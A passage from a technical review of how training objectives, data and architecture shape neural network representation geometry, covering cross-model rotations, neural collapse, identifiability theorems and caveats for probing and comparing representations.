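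In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) found a clearer effect of architecture near the output. They gave 200 short prompts to Mamba and four transformers from different organisations, and used 160 of them to measure how often a prompt had the same nearest neighbour in two models. In the final layer, the nearest neighbour matched for 38.8% of prompts in pairs of transformers and 23.0% in pairs that included Mamba, compared with 0.6% expected by chance. Three quarters of the way through the layers, the gap between the two kinds of pair was close to zero. A second set of prompts gave the same pattern. In three of the transformers, the representations change sharply in the last layer, in partly the same way, while Mamba's do not. But Mamba was the only state-space model tested, and the researchers note that averaging over tokens, as they did, may understate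 how well its representations match those of the transformers.

### A rotation from one model to another

If two models arrange their inputs in the same way, a rotation should convert the representations of one into those of the other. *Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can use a representation converted this way. Given the words "The capital of Germany is", a model answers "Berlin". The researchers took another model's representation of "France", converted it, and substituted it for the first model's representation of "Germany". They counted the transfer as a success if the answer changed to "Paris".

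The conversion uses only a rotation *R* and one scaling factor *s*:

$$\hat{z}_B = \mu_B + s\,R\,(z_A - \mu_A)$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the two models' mean representations. The rotation is the Procrustes solution, fitted to fewer than 5,000 facts that both models know, and *s* matches the spread of the two clouds. When the models differ in width, *R* maps between spaces of different dimension while preserving angles as far as possible.

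Cheng and colleagues tested 20 pairs drawn from 12 base models with 1.5 to 27 billion weights. The models come from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek, Falcon, Granite and GLM families. They made the swap at the last token of the subject's name, where early to middle layers gather the information the model uses to look up a fact. For each pair, the researchers chose the two layers that worked best on a separate set of facts.

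The median success rate was 41%, and random or shuffled rotations never exceeded 2.2%. Replacing "Germany" with the model's own representation of "France" worked 55% of the time, so the rotation achieved about three quarters of what was possible. More flexible maps rarely helped. An unrestricted linear map fitted by ridge regression beat the rotation for one pair and did worse for eleven. Mapping through a third model kept a median of 99% of the direct rotation's accuracy.

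Model family made little difference. The median was 43% for the nine pairs within a family and 40% for the eleven pairs across families. The shared geometry therefore doesn't depend on the details that differ between developers' models. But all twelve models are transformers trained to predict the next token, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the architecture. It also covers only one kind of content, at one position in the sentence.

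Rotations work less well when the content is more varied. Gabriel and colleagues rotated the representations from their five models towards a common average arrangement, then tested whether a prompt's representation in one model landed nearest to the same prompt's in another. In the final layer, it did so 91 to 93% of the time, compared with 82 to 85% for unrestricted linear maps. In the middle layers, linear maps did better, with 56 to 67% compared with 26 to 40% for rotations. Two directions held at least 98% of the variance in those layers of each transformer, and a rotation can't correct the mismatch if models stretch their representations differently. Cheng and colleagues may have avoided this problem by using only the names of subjects.

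The success of these rotations does not show that networks converge on the same neurons, although Trask (2026) draws that conclusion in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*. If the neurons matched, reordering them would be enough to align the networks. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports that independently trained transformers differ by what looks like a random rotation, which would leave hardly any neuron with a counterpart. A single Procrustes fit was enough to transfer autoencoder features from one model to the other. Some neurons do recur across models. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, found that the number of these neurons grows less than proportionally with model size in language models of up to 30 billion weights.

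Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated between text-embedding models without any matched examples, so their method must rely only on the shapes of the two sets of embeddings. It worked across different architectures, sizes and training sets, which suggests that much of the arrangement of whole texts stays the same when the architecture changes.

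### More tokens than dimensions

Next-token prediction uses the same cross-entropy loss that leads image classifiers towards neural collapse, with tokens as the classes. But a simplex with *K* corners needs at least *K* − 1 dimensions, and Pythia-1.4B has 2,048 dimensions for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so the classes can't all be equally far apart. Four classes, for example, can form a tetrahedron in three dimensions, but in a plane the most even arrangement is a square, where neighbouring corners have a cosine of 0 and opposite corners a cosine of −1.

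Text also lacks the fixed labels that collapse requires. "She drank a cup of" and "He spilled the" may both precede "tea", but the second could just as well precede "beans". Cross-entropy is lower when a network predicts different next-token probabilities for the two phrases, which favors keeping their representations apart. Some tokens are also thousands of times as common as others, which breaks the symmetry between classes.

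In their 2024 paper *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan looked for partial collapse in transformers of various widths and depths trained on simple children's stories. They replaced the simplex with a weaker standard, under which the mean representations for different next tokens have similar lengths and spread evenly in all directions. Larger models and longer training brought the representations closer to several of the collapse properties, and models that came closer tended to predict new text better. Some of this link remained among models of the same size. The loss thus moves language models toward collapse, as it does image classifiers, but the text and the number of dimensions determine how close they can get.

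### Geometry that comes from the data

The calendar months form a circle in the representations of many language models. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle to a symmetry in text: how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them. They prove that this symmetry produces the circle in word embeddings and confirm the theory in text-embedding models and large language models.

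Four seasons are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the association between two mentions of a season is 4 if they name the same one, 2 if they name adjacent ones and 1 if they name opposite ones. A network whose inner products reproduce these values has to represent the seasons using the eigenvectors of this table:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 & 1 & 2\\ 2 & 4 & 2 & 1\\ 1 & 2 & 4 & 2\\ 2 & 1 & 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

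The largest eigenvalue, 9, belongs to a code that gives every season the same value, so it doesn't affect distances. The next largest, 3, belongs to two codes, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). Used as coordinates, these two codes place the seasons at the corners of a square, in calendar order. With twelve months, the square becomes a twelve-sided figure. Any architecture that can reproduce the table will do this if the loss makes it learn how often words occur together.

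Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, used artificial graphs to control the data completely. They trained small transformers to take one node of a 60-node graph and name a node it links to. All the models learned the links almost perfectly. The researchers then computed the rank correlation between distances in the final layer and distances along the graph. A correlation of 1 would mean that the representation preserves the graph's order of distances.

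| Graph | Cross-entropy, 128 dimensions | Even targets, 128 dimensions | Cross-entropy, 32 dimensions | Cross-entropy, 256 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Cycle | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Three links per node | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Small world (a ring with some links rewired) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

The small-world graph always produced a recoverable geometry, and the chain and cycle never did. Reddy and colleagues attribute this to symmetry, because many different arrangements solve the task equally well if nodes are interchangeable. But their control is evidence against symmetry being the main cause. A ring without rewired links has 120 symmetries and still gave a correlation of 0.56, while the random graphs with three links per node had no symmetries and gave 0.33.

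Shared targets explain the results better. In a chain, every node has a different successor, so no two nodes share a target, and cross-entropy favours placing all of them equally far apart. Nothing in the task indicates that node 5 is closer to node 6 than to node 40. In the unrewired ring, each node links to its four nearest neighbours, so two adjacent nodes share two of their four targets. The network has to give them similar outputs, which is easiest if their representations are similar.

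The comparison of losses is weaker evidence than it appears. Ordinary cross-entropy uses one successor at a time as the target, while the alternative spreads the target evenly over all valid successors. Averaged over a node's *k* equally frequent successors, the ordinary loss is

$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v} \log p(v \mid u)$$

which is exactly the alternative. For the chain and the cycle, *k* is 1 and the two losses never differ at all. The experiment thus hardly varies the loss. Even so, the correlation for the small-world graph fell from 0.63 to 0.51, several times the variation between runs, so the noise from using one target at a time seems to matter.

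Architecture mattered for some graphs. Widening the network from 32 to 256 dimensions cut the correlation for the graph with three links per node from 0.62 to 0.28. For the small-world graph, width made no clear difference. The correlation was 0.57 for a network without attention, 0.55 for an embedding followed by a single linear layer, and 0.21 for a plain lookup table. None of these architectures produced a geometry for the chain.

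The structure of the graph therefore mattered more than either the loss formula or the type of network. But the graph enters training only through the targets, which this report counts as part of the objective. In next-token prediction, likewise, the text supplies the targets as well as the inputs, so changing the training text also changes the objective.

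## What can be read off a representation that its objective has shaped?

Interpretability researchers look for clusters in a network's activations, fit probes, compare models and measure the overall shape of the cloud of points to infer what the network has learned and how it produces its outputs. These inferences are less secure if the labels, positive pairs or next-token targets produced the geometry directly, or if the geometry depends on accidents of training that don't affect the output.

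### From a cluster to a concept

Clusters and directions in a representation often match something people can name, as Mahner and colleagues found for the features that many vision networks share. But a cluster of cat photographs does not by itself show that the network has a concept of cats, because a classification loss forms clusters even from random labels. When a cluster of training images matches a training label, it shows only that training worked. Clusters of new images are better evidence of a concept, because the network has to recognise images it was not trained on, but they still reflect a distinction that the labels already contained.

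A more informative check is to look for structure that the loss never rewarded. ImageNet has separate labels for Persian and Siamese cats, and full neural collapse would put the two breeds as far from each other as from lorries. The distance between the breeds, divided by their distance from lorries, would then be 1. A ratio of 0.6 would mean that the network represents a similarity between the breeds that the labels don't contain.

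That likeness might still not amount to a concept, because the two breeds have similar fur and outlines, and even an untrained network preserves some similarity between images. A researcher should also compute the ratio for the raw pixels and for the same architecture with random weights. If it were 0.6 in those cases too, training would have added nothing to the likeness.

One can retrain a contrastive network with different augmentations. If a cluster of red objects disappears once positive pairs differ in colour, the earlier choice of pairs caused it. A cluster that remains under several rules for forming pairs is more likely to come from the images or the architecture.

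### When a feature seems to be missing

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested whether finding no trace of a feature in a representation means that the network doesn't use it. They trained networks on tasks they controlled completely. In the simplest experiment, a four-layer MLP received 32 binary inputs and had two outputs. One output had to copy a single input, and the other had to report whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which no linear function can compute. The two features were statistically independent, and the network learned both perfectly, including on new inputs.

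The researchers then examined the layer just before the outputs, where the two features have the same role because one linear step turns each into an answer. *Representation biases*, a follow-up paper by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in this layer and the hard one only around 5%. A plot of the two main directions of variance showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and no sign of the hard feature. When the researchers kept only those two directions, the network's accuracy on the easy feature was still perfect, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

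The loss doesn't require this imbalance, because an output can read a feature with very little variance perfectly by giving it a large weight. The imbalance comes partly from the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, and that feature's variance kept growing while the network learned the hard one. Training on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance.

A network can also compute a nonlinear feature in more than one way. It can compute "exactly one of A and B" as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and the two methods produce different intermediate patterns. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance explained by every pattern of its four inputs.

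Other properties unrelated to a feature's role had similar effects. A feature present in 10% of the training examples accounted for less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them. When networks were trained to classify an object's colour, texture and shape, colour accounted for the most variance in plain convolutional networks and shape accounted for the most in ResNets, although both learned colour fastest. The architecture thus changed the geometry while the objective stayed the same. But with three objects in each image and only two classes per property, colour and texture accounted for more variance than shape in the ResNets too.

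Such imbalances can mislead comparisons between models. Suppose a representation contains only two independent, balanced features, and the easy one has ten times the variance of the hard one. The representation supports both outputs equally well, but its linear CKA is 0.995 with a network that represents only the easy feature and 0.10 with one that represents only the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues found that, under RSA, two networks trained on hard features could appear less similar to each other than to a network trained only on easy ones. The 2025 paper suggests that models may seem to converge because easy features dominate all their representations.

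A linear probe would have found the hard feature in this experiment, but it can miss features in other networks if they are present only in a nonlinear form or if the researcher probes the wrong layer. Hermann and colleagues, for example, found that shape became harder to decode in the later layers of image classifiers.

A system can use a feature without representing it in a form that a simple probe could find. Homomorphic encryption, which Lampinen and colleagues give as an extreme case, proves this. It is a way of computing on encrypted data in which every intermediate result is correct once decrypted but reveals nothing obvious without the key. There is no evidence that ordinary training produces anything like it. Still, a negative probe result is much stronger if the network's outputs don't depend on the feature either.

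### When agreement follows from the outputs

Two separately trained models may arrange their inputs alike because they fit the same data, rather than because both have discovered the true structure of the world. Models with identical outputs sometimes must have matching representations. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved this in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* for the loss formula that classification, InfoNCE and next-token prediction share.

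Let one network represent an input by *z* and another by *z*′, both with *M* dimensions, and let $w_c$ and $w'_c$ be their output vectors for class *c*. Suppose both give every class the same probability for every input. Then the ratio of the probabilities of any two classes *a* and *b* is also the same. The denominators cancel in this ratio, and taking logarithms leaves

$$(w_a - w_b)^\top z = (w'_a - w'_b)^\top z'$$

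Now choose *M* pairs of classes and put their difference vectors into the columns of two matrices, *L* and *L*′. The *M* equations become $L^\top z = L'^\top z'$. If both matrices are invertible,

$$z = A z', \qquad A = (L^\top)^{-1} L'^\top$$

The matrix *A* doesn't depend on the input, so one linear map converts all of one network's representations into the other's. A representation with this property is identifiable up to a linear map.

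The matrices can be invertible only if there are at least *M* + 1 classes. Language models usually have enough tokens, but a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has only 1,000 classes for 2,048 dimensions. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removes this condition. It proves that if two models give identical probabilities, a linear map connects the parts of their representations that affect those probabilities, even if the models differ in width. The remaining parts can differ arbitrarily. In the ResNet-50, at most 999 dimensions can affect the probabilities, so at least 1,049 are unconstrained even when the outputs are identical.

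The result helps to explain why linear structure recurs across language models. Suppose a linear probe on one model's representation of a text can predict how that model would answer if asked whether the text is in English. Marconato and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the same is true of every model with the same next-token probabilities. The guarantee is weaker for parallel directions. If the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model, the two steps need to be parallel in an equivalent model only within the part of the representation that affects the output.

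Identifiability up to a linear map does not fix distances or neighbours, because a linear map can change both. The theorem also covers only the last layer before the output, whereas interpretability researchers often study the middle layers. When Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, the last layers were much more closely related by linear maps than three earlier layers were.

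The agreement also reflects the training data, which may be wrong. If a body of text repeats a mistake, two models that predict the text perfectly will agree on the mistake.

### Nearly equal outputs, different representations

No two real models have exactly the same outputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly equal outputs don't guarantee similar representations. They measured the difference between outputs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

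An example with four classes in a plane shows why. In one network, the classes A, B, C and D are at the corners of a square in that order, so A is opposite C. In another, the order is A, C, B, D, so A is opposite B. No linear map turns one arrangement into the other, and their linear CKA is 0.5. Each representation has length 1 and points in the direction of its class's output vector, which has length ρ. At ρ = 3, both networks give the correct class a probability of 0.91, and the KL divergence between them is 0.13. At ρ = 10, the CKA is still 0.5, but the divergence is only 0.0005 because the wrong classes have so little probability that their order hardly matters.

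In simulations of this kind, Nielsen and colleagues increased the length of the output vectors from 3 to 18. The divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation, which would be 1 for linearly related representations, never exceeded 0.001.

Rearranged clusters also occur in practice. Two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the average canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other between cars and horses. Someone who saw only the second network might conclude that it had learned a similarity between trucks and horses.

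This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the two networks' outputs, though similar in quality, were not nearly equal (the KL divergence was about 1.1). The experiment also limited the representations to two dimensions. With at least nine, ten classes can form a simplex, and exchanging its corners only rotates or reflects it. This rearrangement would therefore not make the representations dissimilar, although Nielsen and colleagues prove that other kinds of dissimilarity remain possible. Language models have far more tokens than dimensions, so their tokens can't form a simplex and this guarantee doesn't apply.

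A stricter comparison of outputs does guarantee similar representations. It uses the logarithms of the probabilities, so differences in the probabilities of very unlikely classes also count. The guarantee is informative only when this distance is below 1/(2*M*), where *M* is the number of dimensions in the representation. That limit is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0002 for 2,048. The two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart, too far for the guarantee to be informative. In small artificial tasks, wider networks had closer outputs by this measure and more similar representations, which fits the idea that scale promotes agreement.

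Networks with identical outputs can have very different hidden representations. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so every hidden neuron can also be displayed as an image over all possible inputs. One network, which drew a skull, came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary experiment. The researchers rewrote it as an ordinary layered network without changing its computation, and used stochastic gradient descent to train another network to draw the same skull.

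The two networks produced the same picture in very different ways. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because separate pieces of the network handle what should be a single concept, and entangled, because things that should be independent change together, as when the neurons that alter hair colour in a portrait also alter the leaves behind it. The evolved network largely avoided both faults, and changing its weights varied meaningful parts of the picture more cleanly.

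Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large models have the same faults. Their networks draw one image each, and the evolved one had a different history as well as a different training method. The comparison does show that networks can give the correct output for every possible input and still organise their hidden layers differently.

### Good geometry and binding

Many researchers treat an evenly spread cloud of points as a sign of a good representation, and LeJEPA makes such a cloud its training target. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (Chung and Kim, 2026) tested whether even spread predicts binding, the ability to represent which shape is in which position, across 26 vision encoders trained with labels, captions or self-supervised objectives.

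In each trial, a query image shows two shapes side by side, such as a circle on the left and a square on the right. The correct one of four candidate images shows the same arrangement in colours not in the query. Two of the others have the shapes swapped, and the last has a circle on both sides. The encoder's choice is the candidate with the highest cosine similarity to the query, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

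Chung and Kim used photographs from ImageNet to describe the global geometry. They measured isotropy, the share of variance outside the main direction, and the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the cloud of points effectively varies along. The correlations with binding accuracy were 0.11 for isotropy and 0.10 for the participation ratio. A third measure, how evenly each point's neighbours spread out, had a correlation of 0.02.

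A measure of how an encoder responds to small changes in its input was much more successful. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every output coordinate with respect to every pixel. Its singular values $\sigma_i$ give the strength of the response to changes in different directions, and

$$\text{Jacobian effective rank} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

estimates how many directions matter. Chung and Kim sampled 32 directions, so 32 is the maximum. This rank correlated with binding accuracy at 0.69. The table shows some of the encoders.

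| Objective | Architecture | Isotropy | Jacobian effective rank | Binding accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | ResNet-50 | 0.91 | 28.8 | 44.6 |
| VICReg | ResNet-50 | 0.91 | 28.8 | 43.6 |
| SwAV (matching cluster assignments) | ResNet-50 | 0.89 | 29.9 | 34.0 |
| DINOv2 | Vision transformer (base) | 0.94 | 24.2 | 30.2 |
| MoCo v3 | Vision transformer (base) | 0.90 | 16.3 | 22.4 |
| MAE | Vision transformer (base) | 0.33 | 27.9 | 18.2 |
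| CLIP | Vision transformer (base) | 0.91 | 20.8 | 13.8 |
| EVA-CLIP | Vision transformer (large) | 0.92 | 18.1 | 9.0 |

Chung and Kim attribute the differences to the objective. VICReg and Barlow Twins penalise correlations between output coordinates, which discourages an encoder from responding to all changes in the same few directions. Most other losses constrain the response only in directions that affect their own targets. But the three best encoders are also the only ResNet-50s in the collection, and SwAV has the highest rank even though its loss does not penalise correlations. Without these three, the published scores give a correlation of only about 0.46. Training a transformer with VICReg, or testing a ResNet-50 trained on labels, would help show whether the objective or the architecture explains the differences.

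Only 5 of the 26 encoders beat 25%. CLIP's accuracy of about 13% over 500 trials is far below chance, not near it as Chung and Kim say, so CLIP must systematically favour some of the wrong candidates.

A second test avoids confusing the effects of objective and architecture by comparing models with the same objective. Chung and Kim tested 13 versions of CLIP, which differed in size and training data, on SugarCrepe, a benchmark in which a model chooses which of two similar captions fits a photograph. Jacobian rank again correlated with SugarCrepe accuracy (0.69). ImageNet accuracy correlated with it almost as strongly (0.67), but that correlation fell to 0.34 when Chung and Kim controlled for Jacobian rank and architecture, while the correlation for Jacobian rank persisted under the corresponding controls.

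Distances still matter despite these results, because the encoder's answer in the binding test depends entirely on the angles between the query and the candidates. But the overall shape of a cloud of embeddings of unrelated photographs did not predict those angles. A low score doesn't show that an encoder has lost the positions. Chung and Kim trained no probes, and a probe might recover an arrangement that has little effect on cosine similarity.

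### What combining concepts requires

Researchers can also start from an ability and derive the geometry it needs. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, did this for recognizing familiar concepts in new combinations. They consider a fixed encoder and linear classifiers trained on some combinations. They require the classifiers to classify every combination correctly and to give the same probabilities when retrained on another permitted selection of combinations.

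For concepts with two values each, they prove that the representation must then be a sum of one vector per concept:

$$z = \sum_i u_{i,c_i}$$

Here $c_i$ is the value of concept *i*. The difference between the two vectors for one concept must also be at right angles to the difference for any other. For cups and shoes that are red or blue, changing red to blue adds the same vector to the representation of a cup as to that of a shoe, so the four representations form the corners of a parallelogram, which the right-angle condition makes a rectangle.

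Suppose we train the color and object classifiers on a red cup at (1, 1), a blue cup at (1, −1) and a red shoe at (−1, 1). Their widest-margin boundaries are the two axes. A blue shoe at (−1, −1) completes the rectangle, and both classifiers label it correctly. If the encoder puts the blue shoe at (0.5, −1) instead, the object classifier labels it a cup.

The word "requires" in the paper's title holds only if the classifiers' probabilities must stay the same across training selections. With a slightly skewed rectangle, the classifiers could still get every combination right, but their confidence would vary with the training selection. The theorem also assumes that the classifiers are linear and that gradient descent has trained them to the widest margin.

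Trained models meet the two conditions only partly. Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models on images with known combinations of concepts. Sums of concept vectors explained 40 to 60% of the variance relevant to the classifiers, compared with 12 to 42% in a random baseline. The average cosine between directions for different concepts was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 for an untrained network (0 would mean right angles). Models closer to the additive form were also more accurate on unseen combinations, though this correlation doesn't establish that the geometry caused the accuracy.

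Whether a representation is additive depends on which concepts a researcher lists. If an encoder adds one vector each for "circle", "square", "left" and "right", swapping the two shapes leaves the sum unchanged, so the encoder can't represent binding, which here means which shape is on which side. If the concepts are "shape on the left" and "shape on the right", a sum can represent binding perfectly. A good score for the first list therefore doesn't imply a good score on Chung and Kim's test.

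### Checks for reading a representation

It helps to describe what a system does as completely as possible before looking for the representation behind each ability, as Lampinen and colleagues recommend. In their two-feature network, the hard feature can be seen immediately in the outputs but not in the main directions of variance. Pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as two swapped shapes, are useful here because they test a particular distinction. Nobody can list everything a large model does, so a search that finds only the expected features is weak evidence that there are no others.

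Researchers should compare every probe result with the result from an untrained network of the same architecture. In the two-feature experiment, a linear probe could read the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy before any training. To support claims about what all models learn, researchers should also vary the random starting weights and the objective, since models trained the same way may share a geometry for that reason alone.

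An intervention can test whether the network uses what a probe finds. Lampinen and colleagues calculated the difference between the representations predicted with a feature present and with it absent, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. This could flip the network's answer about that feature for every test input without changing its answers about the other feature. The hard feature needed a smaller change than the easy one, so a feature's variance was a poor guide to its effect on the output.

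Interventions can also miss features that matter. Researchers usually choose what to intervene on using the same tools that favour high-variance features, and a strong intervention on one mechanism can mask another's contribution. Sparse autoencoders may share this bias, because their training favours reconstructing the largest variations. Rescaling every direction to equal variance does not fully correct the problem, since it also amplifies noise. In the two-feature network, at most two directions in the layer before the outputs can affect the answers, but rescaling would give all the others the same weight.
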